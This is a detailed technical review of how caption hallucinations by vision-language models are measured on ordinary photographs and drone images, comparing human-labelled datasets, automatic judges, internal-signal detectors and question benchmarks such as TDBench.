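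For a third dataset, presented in *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) had people explain caption errors in writing and draw boxes around the relevant parts of the image. A reviewer checked each annotation. GPT-5 then assigned error types based on the marked errors and written explanations. Gao and colleagues do not report comparing these types with types chosen by people. The types include action, colour, state and size, all of which could count as attributes in HalDec-Bench. Splitting attributes this way can make them look less dominant even if the errors are the same.

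The test set of *GAVEL* has 5,606 sentences and takes its faulty captions from HalDec-Bench, so the two share many of the same errors, and agreement between them would not be independent confirmation. The training set has 35,249 new sentences, which Gao and colleagues selected by having GPT-5 mini rate how well each sentence matched its image and keeping those with low scores. Annotators found errors in all but 7.3% of them. This method collects errors efficiently, but it probably yields too few of the kinds that GPT-5 mini tends to overlook.

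### Whether stronger models make finer errors

Saito and colleagues describe the errors of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro as subtle, and other models have more trouble detecting them. Subtle errors are not necessarily attribute errors, because mistaking one small object for another can be just as hard to notice as a wrong colour. The finding therefore doesn't establish that weak models invent objects while strong ones name the right objects and get finer details wrong, although that is plausible.

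The error shares reported by Wada and colleagues are mixed evidence for the account. Object errors make up 30.1% of GPT-4o's errors, compared with 41.6% for all twelve models, which fits the account. But their share is much higher for Qwen2.5-VL-72B than for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model, whereas the account predicts a lower share for the larger model.

Even so, the larger model may still make fewer object errors, because their share of all errors can rise while their rate falls. Suppose the 7B model made 100 errors in a set of captions and the 72B model made 50 in captions of the same length. Going by their shares, about 27 of the 7B model's errors and 20 of the 72B model's would involve objects. At those shares, the 72B model would make fewer object errors as long as it made less than about 68% as many errors overall as the 7B model. Wada and colleagues report shares but no error rates for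 the two models, so we can't tell from their figures which one makes more object errors.

Finer errors, such as wrong attributes, may well be a larger share of the errors that remain in strong models, but they have probably become rarer too. In HalDec-Bench, GPT-5 gets 6.5% of its sentences wrong, so at most 6.5% can contain an attribute error. ShareGPT gets 26.6% wrong. If at least a quarter of those sentences have a wrong attribute, ShareGPT makes attribute errors more often than GPT-5, even if GPT-5 makes no other kind. A quarter is plausible, given that attributes account for 31% of all errors in the data from Wada and colleagues.

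Strong models still get objects wrong. Category errors are one of the two main types for Gemini-3-Pro on nature photographs, where it makes the fewest errors. The evidence that the overall error rate has fallen is therefore much stronger than the evidence that errors have shifted from objects to details. Newer models are not always more accurate, though. Llama-4, from 2025, gets 14.8% of its sentences wrong, compared with 8.5% for CogVLM, from 2024.

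### Viewpoint and object size in these images

None of these papers reports errors by camera angle. Saito and colleagues sorted their images into twelve domains by content and found that most models make more errors on illustrations and images of text than on buildings and scenery. Most COCO images are probably front-view, but CC12M also contains illustrations, which have no camera position. The charts and screenshots in *DetailVerifyBench* have none either. Its film frames may include some shots from above, but Wang and colleagues do not report results for them separately.

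In the *GAVEL* test set, 54% of the boxes cover between 10,000 and 100,000 pixels, which for a square box means sides of about 100 to 316 pixels. Another 20% cover between 100,000 and a million pixels. Only a small fraction cover less than 1,000 pixels (about 32 by 32), a group that would include a car 28 pixels long in a drone image. The "unknown" option for unrecognisably small objects probably removed some errors about such objects from HalDec-Bench, and therefore from the *GAVEL* test set. Most of the human labels for ordinary photographs thus concern things that an annotator could see clearly, whereas objects in images taken from high up are often hard to see.

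## Human-labelled captions of drone images

The main human-labelled evidence for images taken from above is the Labelled Illusion Dataset (LID), which accompanied *Aerial Mirage*. In their 2026 follow-up, Basak and colleagues describe it as the only public dataset of drone-image captions in which people marked the individual wrong words. About 51% of the captions in its test set contain a marked error. *Aerial Mirage* also examined captions of everyday photographs and found errors in 77% of them, but this does not mean that models describe drone images more accurately.

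### The images

Two models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, wrote the captions in LID. They described images from two collections, AeroCaps and VisDrone, in response to a short prompt and a long one.

*Aerial Mirage* introduced AeroCaps. Ten students aged 20 to 30, from computer science and several engineering fields, wrote the captions, with four different students each writing one caption per image. The guidelines asked for at least five words, preferably in a single sentence that covered the important objects and their relative positions. The longest captions have 40 words.

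These captions are far from complete. Of the four captions for a picture of a roundabout, two mention people and only one mentions a red bus. A script that checked a model's caption against only the other three would count a correct mention of the bus as a hallucination. The guidelines discouraged vague words like "many", but the students used them anyway, so their captions can rarely be used to catch a model's wrong count. The students also described positions differently. One put a metal structure in the middle of a sports ground, and another put it next to a football field. Both may be right, but a model's caption could agree with one and contradict the other. Marking errors directly against the image, as in LID, avoids these problems.

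VisDrone is an older collection for training and testing object detectors. *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes its 10,209 still images from 14 cities in China, with boxes around people and vehicles of ten classes. According to *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), the median training image has 43 labelled objects, and the median object is 34 pixels across. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks its input to 336 by 336 pixels, so a 34-pixel object in a picture 2,000 pixels wide, the largest size in VisDrone, would shrink to about 6 pixels, less than half the width of one of the encoder's patches.

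Neither collection seems to contain only top-down images. *cofga* (2021) describes VisDrone's shooting angles as both vertical and oblique. In AeroCaps, students described food stalls "behind" people and a light post "in the background", which would make little sense if the camera had pointed straight down. Results from LID therefore apply to a mixture of drone views and can't be attributed to the top-down view alone.

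Pooling results from different camera views could hide large differences between them. VisDrone came without view labels, so *Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019) labelled every image by hand with its altitude and its view (front, side or bird). The paper also tested a standard object detector on UAVDT, a drone dataset that already had such labels. The detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it finds objects, was 68 on side views, 53 on front views and 27 on bird views. It fell from 68 at low altitude to 19 at high altitude. Bird views may also come from greater heights, so these figures do not separate the effect of camera tilt from that of object size, and results for a detector may not carry over to captioning models. Matching the VisDrone view labels to LID would show whether caption errors follow the same pattern.

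### What the labels record

The InstructBLIP caption of a busy street, which mentions motorcycles that are not in the image, is an example of how the labels work. Five fields are 1 or 0: any hallucination, object hallucination, position hallucination, count hallucination and missing objects. A "hallucination level" rates severity. This caption's level is 3, but the supplement does not explain the scale. The other fields give the number and names of the hallucinated and missing categories, where each hallucinated word appears and the total number of tokens.

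LID has no separate field for attribute errors. If a model called a red bus green, the general field could record an error, but no type field would identify it as an attribute error. Attribute errors made up 31% of the errors that Wada and colleagues' annotators marked, so an error profile based on LID's type fields could miss a large group of errors.

Each type field also records only whether a caption contains that type of error, not how many times, which makes common errors look less dominant than they are. Suppose a model made an average of 2 object errors and 0.5 count errors per caption, spread at random. About 86% of its captions would get a 1 for object hallucination and 39% would get a 1 for count hallucination. Object errors would be four times as frequent as count errors, but only about twice as many captions would be marked for them. The distortion grows with caption length, because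 long captions can contain many errors of the same type.

The labels place "motorcycles" at the 55th of the caption's 114 tokens, not at its first mention. Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token gives the same total, but the 55th token is "Some", the first word of a sentence saying that some of the motorcycles are parked. The index therefore seems to mark the start of the phrase that contains the third mention.

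### How many captions contain errors

Basak and colleagues used 4,884 LID captions to train programs that detect errors and 1,232 to test them. The test captions divide as follows:

| Marked errors in the caption | Captions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 49.1% |
| One | 358 | 29.1% |
| Several | 269 | 21.8% |

The captions contain about 976 marked errors, if each of the 605 captions without errors counts as one label. This estimate comes from a baseline program that always answers "no hallucination". It is right only about those 605 captions, and its recall, the share of all labels it gets right, is 38.27%, which implies about 1,581 labels in total. Nearly all the other detectors' scores fit the same total. The average is therefore about 0.8 errors per caption overall, and 2.3 in captions with several errors.

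If 976 errors fell on 1,232 captions at random, about 55% of the captions would contain at least one. The actual figure is 51%, so the errors are only slightly clustered. The mix of short and long captions could explain that much clustering by itself, since long captions have more room for errors.

The 51% excludes captions whose only fault is an omission, because a missing object has no word to mark. It may also exclude some hallucinations. The street caption has a position error, but the only word on its list is "motorcycles". If other captions with just a position or count error have no marked word, they would be among the 605, and the true share would be above 51%. Neither the supplement nor the follow-up reports how often annotators agreed on the LID labels. Agreement was low for ordinary photographs in *AlignBench*, and small objects probably make the task harder.

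CHAIR gives a similar result to the human labels. Basak and colleagues report a CHAIRs of 47.89% for the unedited test captions, or 590 captions with an invented object, and a CHAIRi of 7.04%. They then told GPT-5.2 to remove the words that people had marked, without showing it the images. CHAIRs fell to 5.76%, or 71 captions. People must therefore have marked most of the words that CHAIR counted as hallucinations, so missing reference labels cannot have caused many false alarms.

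That would be reassuring, because incomplete labels could make a model look several times as error-prone on drone images. But the follow-up does not specify which reference objects CHAIR used. If the researchers derived them from the LID labels, the two measures would agree automatically.

### Which words are wrong

The best detector most often flagged trucks, cars, handbags, people, cranes, traffic lights, motorcycles, buses and bicycles. Basak and colleagues found this pattern consistent with the human labels, which also include a long list of rare objects. An object may be flagged often only because models mention it often. Models mention cars in most street scenes, so even a low error rate per mention would produce many errors about cars. Ranking the objects by risk would require dividing each object's errors by its number of mentions.

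Many of the vehicle errors may come from misnaming real objects. One caption in the follow-up describes a truck parked next to a tree, but the picture shows a car. Small size could explain that mistake, since a car and a small truck look similar from high above. Size is a weaker explanation for why a model called an auto-rickshaw a car. Auto-rickshaws are probably rare in the models' training pictures, so a model could make the same mistake with a street-level photo. VisDrone's ten classes include tricycles and tricycles with awnings, neither of which is among COCO's 80 classes. Some errors on drone images may therefore be due to the places photographed rather than the drone's height.

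Handbags are harder to explain as misnamed objects. In most drone images a handbag would cover only a few pixels, so a model probably could not recognise one. The models may mention handbags because people in ordinary street photographs often carry them. All the objects on the list except cranes, eight of the nine, are COCO classes. This fits the idea that models default to familiar objects, but it is weak evidence because streets contain many of these objects anyway.

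Annotators may mark a true statement as a hallucination if the image does not support it. For example, a model may say that a woman is carrying a handbag when she is, but the resolution is too low for anyone to see it. In HalDec-Bench, the "unknown" option would have removed that sentence.

Marked words are most often nouns, followed by verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns. The verbs and adjectives suggest that annotators also marked wrong actions and attributes, even though LID has no field for them. However, a word's part of speech does not determine its error type. For example, "left" is a noun in "on the left" but would be part of a spatial error, and a wrong noun can be an invented object or a misnamed one. The test set has only 976 marked errors, so people could sort them by hand to produce a proper error profile.

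Basak and colleagues attribute errors on aerial images partly to changing viewpoints and small objects, and the detector results on UAVDT support these two causes, at least in combination. They also mention uneven class sizes, but these better explain the difficulties of a detector trained on LID than they explain the original errors, since LLaVA and InstructBLIP generated their captions before LID existed.

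An experiment in the *Aerial Mirage* supplement shows that text can also contribute. The researchers gave LLaVA two captioned pictures of parking lots as examples and asked it to describe a third picture. Three of the five sentences in its answer were word-for-word copies from the example captions, including the claim that "at least 13 cars" were visible, and the other two were close paraphrases. The count may be true of the third picture, but LLaVA evidently did not get it by counting. The supplement shows only one such case, and ordinary captioning involves no example captions to copy. Still, the result makes it plausible that stock phrases from training, such as cars "parked in rows", appear in captions for similar reasons.

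### LLaVA's captions of COCO photographs

*Aerial Mirage* also tests GPT-4 and other models as judges of captions, using captions that LLaVA wrote for 200 COCO images with the prompt "Describe the image briefly". The researchers labelled each caption as containing a hallucination or not, and found hallucinations in 77.11% of them. No whole number out of 200 gives that percentage, but 155 out of 201 does, so the sample may have had one more image than reported.

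LLaVA's error rate is 26 percentage points higher on COCO images than on the drone images in the LID test set, even though its training data included COCO images. With samples of this size, chance would typically shift the COCO figure by no more than about 6 points and the LID figure by no more than about 3. The gap must therefore have other causes, several of which are unrelated to the camera.

The choice of models could explain why the error rate is lower on LID than on COCO. The COCO figure of 77% is for LLaVA alone, whereas the LID figure of 51% combines LLaVA and InstructBLIP. If each model wrote half of the LID captions and LLaVA made errors in 77% of its own, an error rate of 25% for InstructBLIP would give the combined figure of 51%. InstructBLIP's rate could be that low if many of its captions are short, and in the tests by Li and colleagues they had only about eight words. LLaVA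 could therefore make errors as often on drone images as on COCO images, or even more often.

Length may also contribute, since Zheng and colleagues found that models hallucinate more in longer answers. LLaVA's "brief" captions were long, with the nine faulty ones in the supplement averaging 90 words and ranging from 59 to 111. InstructBLIP's answer to the long prompt about the busy street is similar, at 100 words, but LID also includes answers to the short prompt. If errors were independent and equally likely throughout a caption, halving the length of the COCO captions would lower the share with an error from 77% to 52%, almost exactly the LID figure.

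The LID captions are probably not that short on average. If errors were independent, their CHAIR scores would imply about nine object mentions per caption, nearly as many as in the 100-word street caption. The true number could be quite different, because errors cluster and captions repeat words. Still, length may well explain only part of the gap.

Crowded scenes can also make vague statements less likely to be false. In a caption of a baseball photograph from COCO, the researchers counted "several other people in the scene" as a hallucination because too few people were visible. The same words would usually be true of a VisDrone image with dozens of people and vehicles. They would also be true of a street-level photograph of a crowd, so this effect comes from the scene's content, not the viewpoint.

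Annotators may also overlook more errors on drone images. A person can see at a glance whether a bedroom has a fireplace, but may have to zoom in and search a whole street to rule out a motorcycle. The measured error rate for drone images would be too low if annotators often accepted objects they could not find, and too high if they marked all such objects as errors.

The COCO check has one caption per image, while LID has up to four because two models each answered two prompts. If every image had all four, LID's 6,116 captions would describe only 1,529 images. Captions of the same image are likely to share errors, for example when both models mistake the same auto-rickshaw for a car. The 51% is therefore less certain than it would be if its 1,232 captions were independent.

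The gap almost disappears when hallucination is measured with CHAIRs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% on COCO in Wang and Lai's test, compared with 47.9% for LID. This comparison has the same problems with models, prompts and lengths, and CHAIR counts only invented objects. It still shows that the size of the apparent difference depends heavily on what counts as an error.

### What a matched comparison would need

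A fair test would use the same models and prompts on both kinds of image. The researchers would report caption length and count errors per claim, so that a model could not improve its score by writing less. The same annotators would label both sets with the same error types, including attribute errors, and with an "unknown" option for things too small to judge. The researchers would also report how often the annotators chose "unknown", because excluding those claims could hide much of the effect of small objects.

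The scenes should match too. A kitchen and a motorway differ in more than viewpoint, so ideally the researchers would photograph the same street from the pavement and from a drone at the same time. *Multiview Aerial Visual Recognition (MAVREC)* (2023) lists VisDrone as having only an aerial view, so VisDrone cannot provide such pairs. To separate the effects of height and camera tilt, the researchers could use the drone images from *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), a benchmark with set flight heights and two camera angles, recorded in each filename. Those images would still need captions and human labels.

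The number of captions needed depends on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 50% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 385 captions from each viewpoint, ideally each of a different image. They would need more to compare individual error types. If count errors occurred in 5% of captions from one viewpoint and 8% from the other, they would need about 1,060 captions from each. LID's test set has that many, but the COCO check has about 200, which is too few for either comparison.

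## Automatic judges tested against human labels

An automatic judge is a model that checks captions for errors in place of a person. It is much cheaper than human checking. Wang and colleagues paid an annotation company 12 to 17 yuan for each long caption in *DetailVerifyBench*, while a small detector trained by Basak and colleagues takes 0.06 seconds per caption and could process all of LID in under seven minutes. That speed would make a large comparison of viewpoints easy, but the comparison would be reliable only if the judge found every type of error equally well in both kinds of image, and the tests so far suggest that no judge does.

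### Judges that rely on reference captions

*Aerial Mirage* tested four models as judges of LLaVA's captions for 200 COCO photographs. Each judge received LLaVA's caption, five human captions of the same photograph and a list of labelled bounding boxes. Only Gemini-pro-vision also received the image. The judges were asked to rate the hallucination in LLaVA's caption from 0 (none) to 10 and list the mistakes. The researchers then marked each judge's answers as correct or incorrect by hand.

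One photograph shows two giraffes and several zebras at a water hole. LLaVA's caption mentioned only "a giraffe", which it described as drinking. The researchers considered the rest of the caption mostly correct, so a good judge would have given a low score and flagged the wrong count.

| Judge | Score | Found the wrong count | False objections include |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8 | No | Giraffe drinking |
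| GPT-4 | 9.5 | No | Watering hole, giraffe drinking |
| Gemini-pro | 4 | No | Watering hole |
| Gemini-pro-vision | 3 | No | Watering hole, giraffe drinking, an impala |

The judges could have got this right from the text in their prompt. It listed boxes for two giraffes, and one human caption mentioned a water hole while another described giraffes drinking. GPT-4 and Gemini-pro rejected the watering hole because it had no box, but COCO has no box class for water holes. They made the same kind of mistake as a script with an incomplete word list, even though their prompt contained the missing information. Gemini-pro-vision hallucinated the impala, which was not in LLaVA's output.

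In the baseball photograph, the judges flagged the batter's white trousers and a player standing behind him. LLaVA had described both correctly, but the references do not make either clear. The researchers did not count such objections against the judges, because the judges had followed the information they were given. That is fair when testing whether a judge can follow its prompt, but an error profile would wrongly count the trousers as an attribute error and the player as an object error.

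This problem would probably be worse for drone images, since the AeroCaps captions often omit objects such as the red bus at the roundabout. It would affect long captions more than short ones, as missing labels do in CHAIR.

GPT-4 did much better in *HALP* (2026), which tests ways to predict hallucinations before a VLM starts writing. It agreed with the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. But the examples were probably clear-cut, since the experts also agreed closely with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the caption sentences in *AlignBench*. Agreement on whether an answer contains a hallucination is also weak evidence that a judge can find and classify each error in a long caption.

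People also find it harder to identify the type and extent of a hallucination than to notice one. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) reports agreement scores between annotators of 0.41 to 0.57 on whether a hallucination was present, depending on how the researchers obtained the samples. Agreement on the exact words involved was 0.42, and it fell to 0.31 when the error type also had to match. A judge that disagrees with a human label about the type or extent of an error is therefore not always wrong.

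### Detectors on drone captions

Basak and colleagues tested judges that look at the image and need no reference captions. Each detector had to list the hallucinated words in a LID caption or answer "None". The main score is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the detector's answers that match human labels:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{matches}}{\text{detector's answers}+\text{human labels}}$$

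The baseline program that always answers "None" never finds an error, but its F1 is 43.0% because "None" counts as a match for the 605 captions without marked errors. With 1,232 answers and about 1,581 human labels, the F1 is 2 × 605 / (1,232 + 1,581). Basak and colleagues therefore also scored some of the detectors on only the 627 captions with errors, where this program gets zero.

| Detector | F1, all captions | F1, captions with errors |
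|---|---|---|
| Always "None" | 43.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no LID training | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| InternVL3-8B, no LID training | 49.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 51.1% | Not reported |
| HalLocalizer, LID training | 51.7% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 70.0% | Not reported |
| InternVL3-8B, LID training | 79.3% | 72.0% |

The ranking is different in the second column. HalLocalizer, a detector from Park and colleagues that classifies each token as hallucinated or not, gets most of its 51.7% from captions without errors. On the full set, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores below the program that always answers "None". It is much better than HalLocalizer at finding real errors, but it also flags many correct words.

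GPT-5.4-mini also gave too many answers when it didn't reason. Its precision and recall imply about 2,870 answers, nearly twice the number of human labels. With a little reasoning, it gave about 1,860 answers and matched slightly more labels (1,205 instead of 1,137). Reasoning helped mainly by removing false alarms.

The best detector was InternVL3-8B after training on LID, but its lead over GPT-5.4-mini may not come entirely from better vision. An answer counts as a match only if it covers the same words as the human label. If a detector lists "parked truck" where people marked "truck", that counts as both a false alarm and a miss. Training on LID teaches a detector which words the annotators usually mark. It may also teach it that captions often mention handbags that are not there, which would improve its score even if it ignored the image. Running the detector with the wrong image would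 show how much it relies on such patterns.

Even this detector missed about a third of the marked errors, finding about 662 of 976. It also wrongly flagged words in about 56 of the 605 captions without errors. It had particular trouble with fountains, dump trucks and fire trucks. LID records error types for each caption but not for each marked word, so the scores do not show whether the detector misses errors in position or count more often than errors about objects.

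The detector did worse on captions with several errors. It gave the right answer for 84% of captions with a single label, but it found every error in only 40% of the 269 captions with more than one. The overall scores imply that it found roughly 60% of the individual errors in those captions. This difference could make the effect of caption length look smaller than it is. Suppose short captions contained one error each and the detector found 84% of them, while long captions contained three each and it found 60%. It would report 0.84 errors per short caption and 1.8 per long one, so the number of errors would appear to roughly double when it had actually tripled.

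Basak and colleagues also trained and tested detectors on HalLoc, which contains ordinary photographs. InternVL3-8B reached an F1 of 86.2% there, 7 points higher than on LID, and HalLocalizer reached 74.1%, 22 points higher. Basak and colleagues take this as evidence that errors are harder to detect in aerial images. However, the smallest version of InternVL3 scored slightly lower on HalLoc (74.7%) than on LID (76.9%). HalLoc's errors are also artificial, which can make them much easier to find than real ones.

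### Real errors and inserted errors

Wang and colleagues measured this difference with the two versions of *DetailVerifyBench*. They asked models to copy the captions and mark the wrong words. On real errors that Gemini-3-Pro had made, the best F1 was 0.13, from Qwen3.5-397B. On errors that another model had inserted into the corrected captions, the best was 0.66, from Gemini-3.1-Pro.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap. About 37% of the original captions contain no errors, so recall is undefined for them. If the researchers counted those captions as zero, a perfect detector would score only 0.63. The best actual score would still be about a fifth of that maximum.

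The table shows the share of wrong words that Qwen3.5-397B found for seven types of error.

| Error type | Real errors | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misread text | 38% | 89% |
| Material | 37% | 67% |
| Number | 26% | 65% |
| Colour | 22% | 79% |
| Category | 22% | 65% |
| Shape | 21% | 57% |
| Spatial relation | 14% | 69% |

The model seems about as good at checking spatial relations as categories when errors are inserted, but spatial relations are its weakest type when errors are real. Most of the other models also found less than 15% of real spatial errors. Spatial errors were the most common type in these captions, so a profile based on such a judge would greatly understate them.

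Some of the differences between types may come from the images, because misread text and spatial errors mostly occur in different domains. Inserted errors are useful for comparing judges, because judges that did well on them usually did well on real errors too (rank correlation for F1 was 0.86). However, results on inserted errors give a poor estimate of how many real errors a judge will find.

### Errors and captions that judges find hard

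Judging single sentences is easier than marking words. In HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues gave each detector an image and one sentence and had it rate the sentence's correctness from 0 to 100. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence is rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. Gemini-3-Pro had the best average across eight captioning models, at 79.8%, followed by GPT-5 at 77.9%.

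Detectors were worst at recognising errors in direction (which way something faces) and number. They tended to rate sentences with these errors as more correct than sentences with other errors. Both types could matter more in drone images, which may show dozens of cars pointing in different directions.

A judge may be able to explain a count error that it would not have noticed by itself. In *GAVEL*, Gao and colleagues gave models sentences, nearly all of which contained a mistake, and asked them to explain it. GPT-5 scored 72 out of 100 for quantity errors, close to its average of 70, compared with 78 for objects, 68 for location and 66 for colour. But GPT-5 also graded the explanations, including its own, so its scores may be inflated. Qwen3-VL-30B, which did not grade itself, had a larger gap between objects (70) and quantity (52).

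Models also had trouble showing where an error was. GPT-5 drew a box that matched the human one in 34.1% of cases when the area shared by the two boxes had to be at least 30% of the area they covered together. With a 50% threshold, the figure fell to 17.4%. The test is stricter for small objects. If a box is five pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 90% for an object 100 pixels wide but only 33% for one 10 pixels wide. Box accuracy could therefore be much lower on drone images, where objects are often small, even if the model's position errors were the same size in pixels.

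In HalDec-Bench, the model best at locating the error in a sentence succeeded only 24.2% of the time, even though it was told that the sentence contained one. A judge that is useful for counting faulty sentences may therefore be poor at identifying error types, since the type depends on which words are wrong.

The captioning model also affects the results. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 85.4% on ShareGPT's captions but only 60.4% on Gemini-3-Pro's, probably because stronger models make subtler errors. Judges also tend to favour their own captions. Gemini-3-Pro scored 83.0% on Llama-4's captions and 54.2% on its own, barely better than guessing. Its captions were difficult for every judge, so favouritism does not explain the whole drop. The evidence is clearer for GPT-4o, which scored 58.2% on its own captions while GPT-5 scored 72.3% on the same ones.

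Using several judges can reduce these problems. Saito and colleagues averaged the ratings of Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini, which raised the AUROC by up to 4.5 points over the better of the two. But for captions written by Llama-4, the average was slightly worse than GPT-5-mini alone. Asking a model to reason before rating helped Llama-4 on most captions but gave mixed results for GPT-4.1-mini.

Judges can also distort the pattern of errors within a caption. GPT-4o and Llama-4 gave higher ratings to sentences near the start of a caption, whether or not they were correct. The models rated each sentence alone, with no information about its position, so the cause was probably style, as opening sentences are often general. If a judge misses more errors near the start, the error rate will seem to rise more steeply along the caption than it does. The detector on LID biased results in the opposite direction,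 because it missed more errors in captions that had several. It is hard to tell which bias is larger without human labels.

### Signals inside the captioning model

Some detectors use signals that the captioning model produces while it writes, such as the probability of each word or the attention weight between a word and the image. These detectors take little compute because they need no second model. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* tests seven such methods on captions that six VLMs wrote for 5,000 COCO images. The researchers used CHAIR to label the captions, so the main results cover only invented objects.

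The best method had an average AUROC of 81.3%. A rule that rates later words as more likely to be hallucinated reached 79.7% without using the image or the meaning of the words. Attention weights also change with word position, so a method based on attention may partly measure a word's position in the caption.

To find out which methods depend on the image, the researchers replaced each photograph with a plain grey picture but kept the caption and labels. A method that relies on the image should then do no better than chance. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the performance of the two attention-based methods hardly changed, while the methods based on word probabilities fell to chance or below. The results differed somewhat between models, and for some models a method could be sensitive to both position and image.

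The researchers also asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first. Hallucinations then appeared earlier in LLaVA's captions, and its attention-based methods fell to near chance. Drone images might cause a similar failure even with an ordinary prompt. A caption of an everyday photograph can start with large, easy objects and move on to small, hard ones, but almost every object is small in an image taken from high up. Position in the caption may therefore be a much weaker clue to hallucination in drone images.

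For LLaVA, methods that use attention or internal representations clearly beat word probabilities at detecting hallucinations that the model would also write when given the grey picture. They had no consistent advantage for hallucinations that depended on the image. If a model calls a small car a truck because the two look alike from above, the error probably depends on the image, so these methods may help less.

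The signals complement each other. A combination of all seven methods and word position reached an average precision of 0.71 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 0.51 for position alone and 0.23 for guessing. But the researchers fitted the combination on COCO images, so anyone using it on drone images would first have to test it against human labels for those images.

### How judge errors change an error profile

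If a share *p* of claims is wrong, and a judge flags a share *s* of the wrong claims and a share *f* of the correct ones, the error rate it reports is

$$m=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

When errors are rare, false alarms can make up most of the error rate a judge reports. In HalDec-Bench, GPT-5 and ShareGPT got 6.5% and 26.6% of their sentences wrong. A judge that found 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct sentences would report 14.6% and 28.6%. ShareGPT's error rate would seem about twice as high as GPT-5's, when it is about four times as high.

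The same calculation shows how a judge could create a difference between viewpoints. Suppose a model got 10% of its claims wrong on both photographs and drone images. If the judge found 80% of the errors on photographs and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct claims, the measured error rate would be 12.5%. If small objects in the drone images lowered the share of errors found to 60% and raised the share of correct claims flagged to 15%, the measured error rate would be 19.5%.

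A judge can also change the apparent mix of error types. If it found 80% of the object errors but only 40% of the count errors in captions with 100 object errors and 50 count errors, the share of count errors would appear to be 20% instead of 33%. False alarms would distort the mix further if they were mostly of one type.

Researchers can correct for these biases if they know *s* and *f*, because the formula gives

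$$p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

They would have to measure both values on human-labelled captions, separately for each error type, viewpoint and range of caption lengths. A judge's confidence can help people decide what to check first. When Basak and colleagues used a second model to correct the flagged words, evaluators judged 92% of the corrections to be improvements in the quarter of cases with the most confident flags, and 52% in the quarter with the least confident. However, checking doubtful flags cannot find errors that the detector missed.

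For invented objects in ordinary photographs, a strong judge and a modest human-labelled sample may be enough. Counts, directions and positions need many more human labels, as do drone images, for which LID provides no scores by type. Calibrating a judge takes the most human labelling when errors are rare. If a judge detects about 60% of count errors, researchers need roughly 92 human-labelled count errors to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. If one caption in 20 contains a count error, people would have to check about 1,840 captions for each viewpoint to find that many, which is more than the 1,060 needed to compare count-error rates of 5% and 8% by hand.

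## Question tests on drone and satellite images

Comparing types of error takes less work with questions that have known answers than with labelled captions. Each question tests one type, so nobody has to find and classify mistakes afterwards, and a script can do most of the scoring. But the model no longer chooses what to mention, so its scores don't measure how often its captions contain each type of error.

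### TDBench and its two scores

*TDBench* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 questions about images taken from above, 200 in each of ten categories. Four categories match common caption errors: whether an object is present, what attributes it has, how objects are arranged, and how many there are. A fifth, "hallucination detection", tests whether a model can tell the real content of an image from fabricated answer choices. The other five cover the overall scene, an object's place in a three-by-three grid, its exact coordinates, comparisons between objects, and changes between two pictures.

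Most of the images come from public drone collections, and the rest from CARLA, a driving simulator. Suitable photographs were scarce. Hou and colleagues went through 8,629 VisDrone images and considered only 595 of them (7%) to be top-down. LID, the set of human-labelled drone captions, also includes VisDrone images. If they are typical of the collection, most of them show the ground at a slant.

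Nearly all the questions are multiple choice, with two to four answers in random order. The researchers resized every image to 512 by 512 pixels and did not tell the models that the camera was overhead. Six people reviewed the questions, and the team corrected or removed those that people could not answer at that size, so wrong answers can't be blamed on objects that nobody could see.

The benchmark has two scores. The one-pass score is the share of questions a model answers correctly about the original image. For the four-rotation score, the model also answers each question with the image turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and gets credit only if all four answers are right. Turning a top-down image only imitates a drone facing another way, so the test is fair here, though it would be unfair for a street-level photograph. If a question depends on direction, its wording changes to match the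 rotation, so "top left" becomes "top right" after a quarter turn clockwise.

### Scores by type of question

The table gives the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model overall, and the averages of all 16 models tested, in per cent.

| Category | Gemini, one pass | Gemini, four rotations | Average, one pass | Average, four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 89.5 | 81.0 | 65.1 | 48.1 |
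| Attributes | 88.0 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 55.0 |
| Spatial relations | 82.5 | 62.0 | 54.5 | 24.6 |
| Counting | 52.5 | 28.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 |
| Fabricated choices | 73.0 | 52.5 | 71.3 | 56.6 |

Counting had the lowest one-pass score of these five categories for 15 of the 16 models. With 200 questions, chance can easily shift a score near 50% by 7 percentage points, but it can't explain the 30-point gap between Gemini's scores for spatial relations and counting. Gemini's scores for presence and attributes are too close to rank.

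Twelve of the models did better on attribute questions than on presence questions, even though a model should have to find an object before it can name its colour. Attribute questions tend to involve larger objects, because people must be able to see the attribute, while presence questions can involve tiny ones. Hou and colleagues took the hard images for a separate study of magnification from the presence and grid-location questions.

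Scores on fabricated choices barely correlate with scores on presence (−0.1 across the 16 models). Phi-4 got 80.5% on fabricated choices but only 28.0% on presence, while LLaVA-1.5 got 49.0% and 73.0%. A tendency to reject whatever is offered would produce scores like Phi-4's, and a tendency to accept it would produce scores like LLaVA-1.5's. A high score on fabricated choices is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a model recognizes image content accurately.

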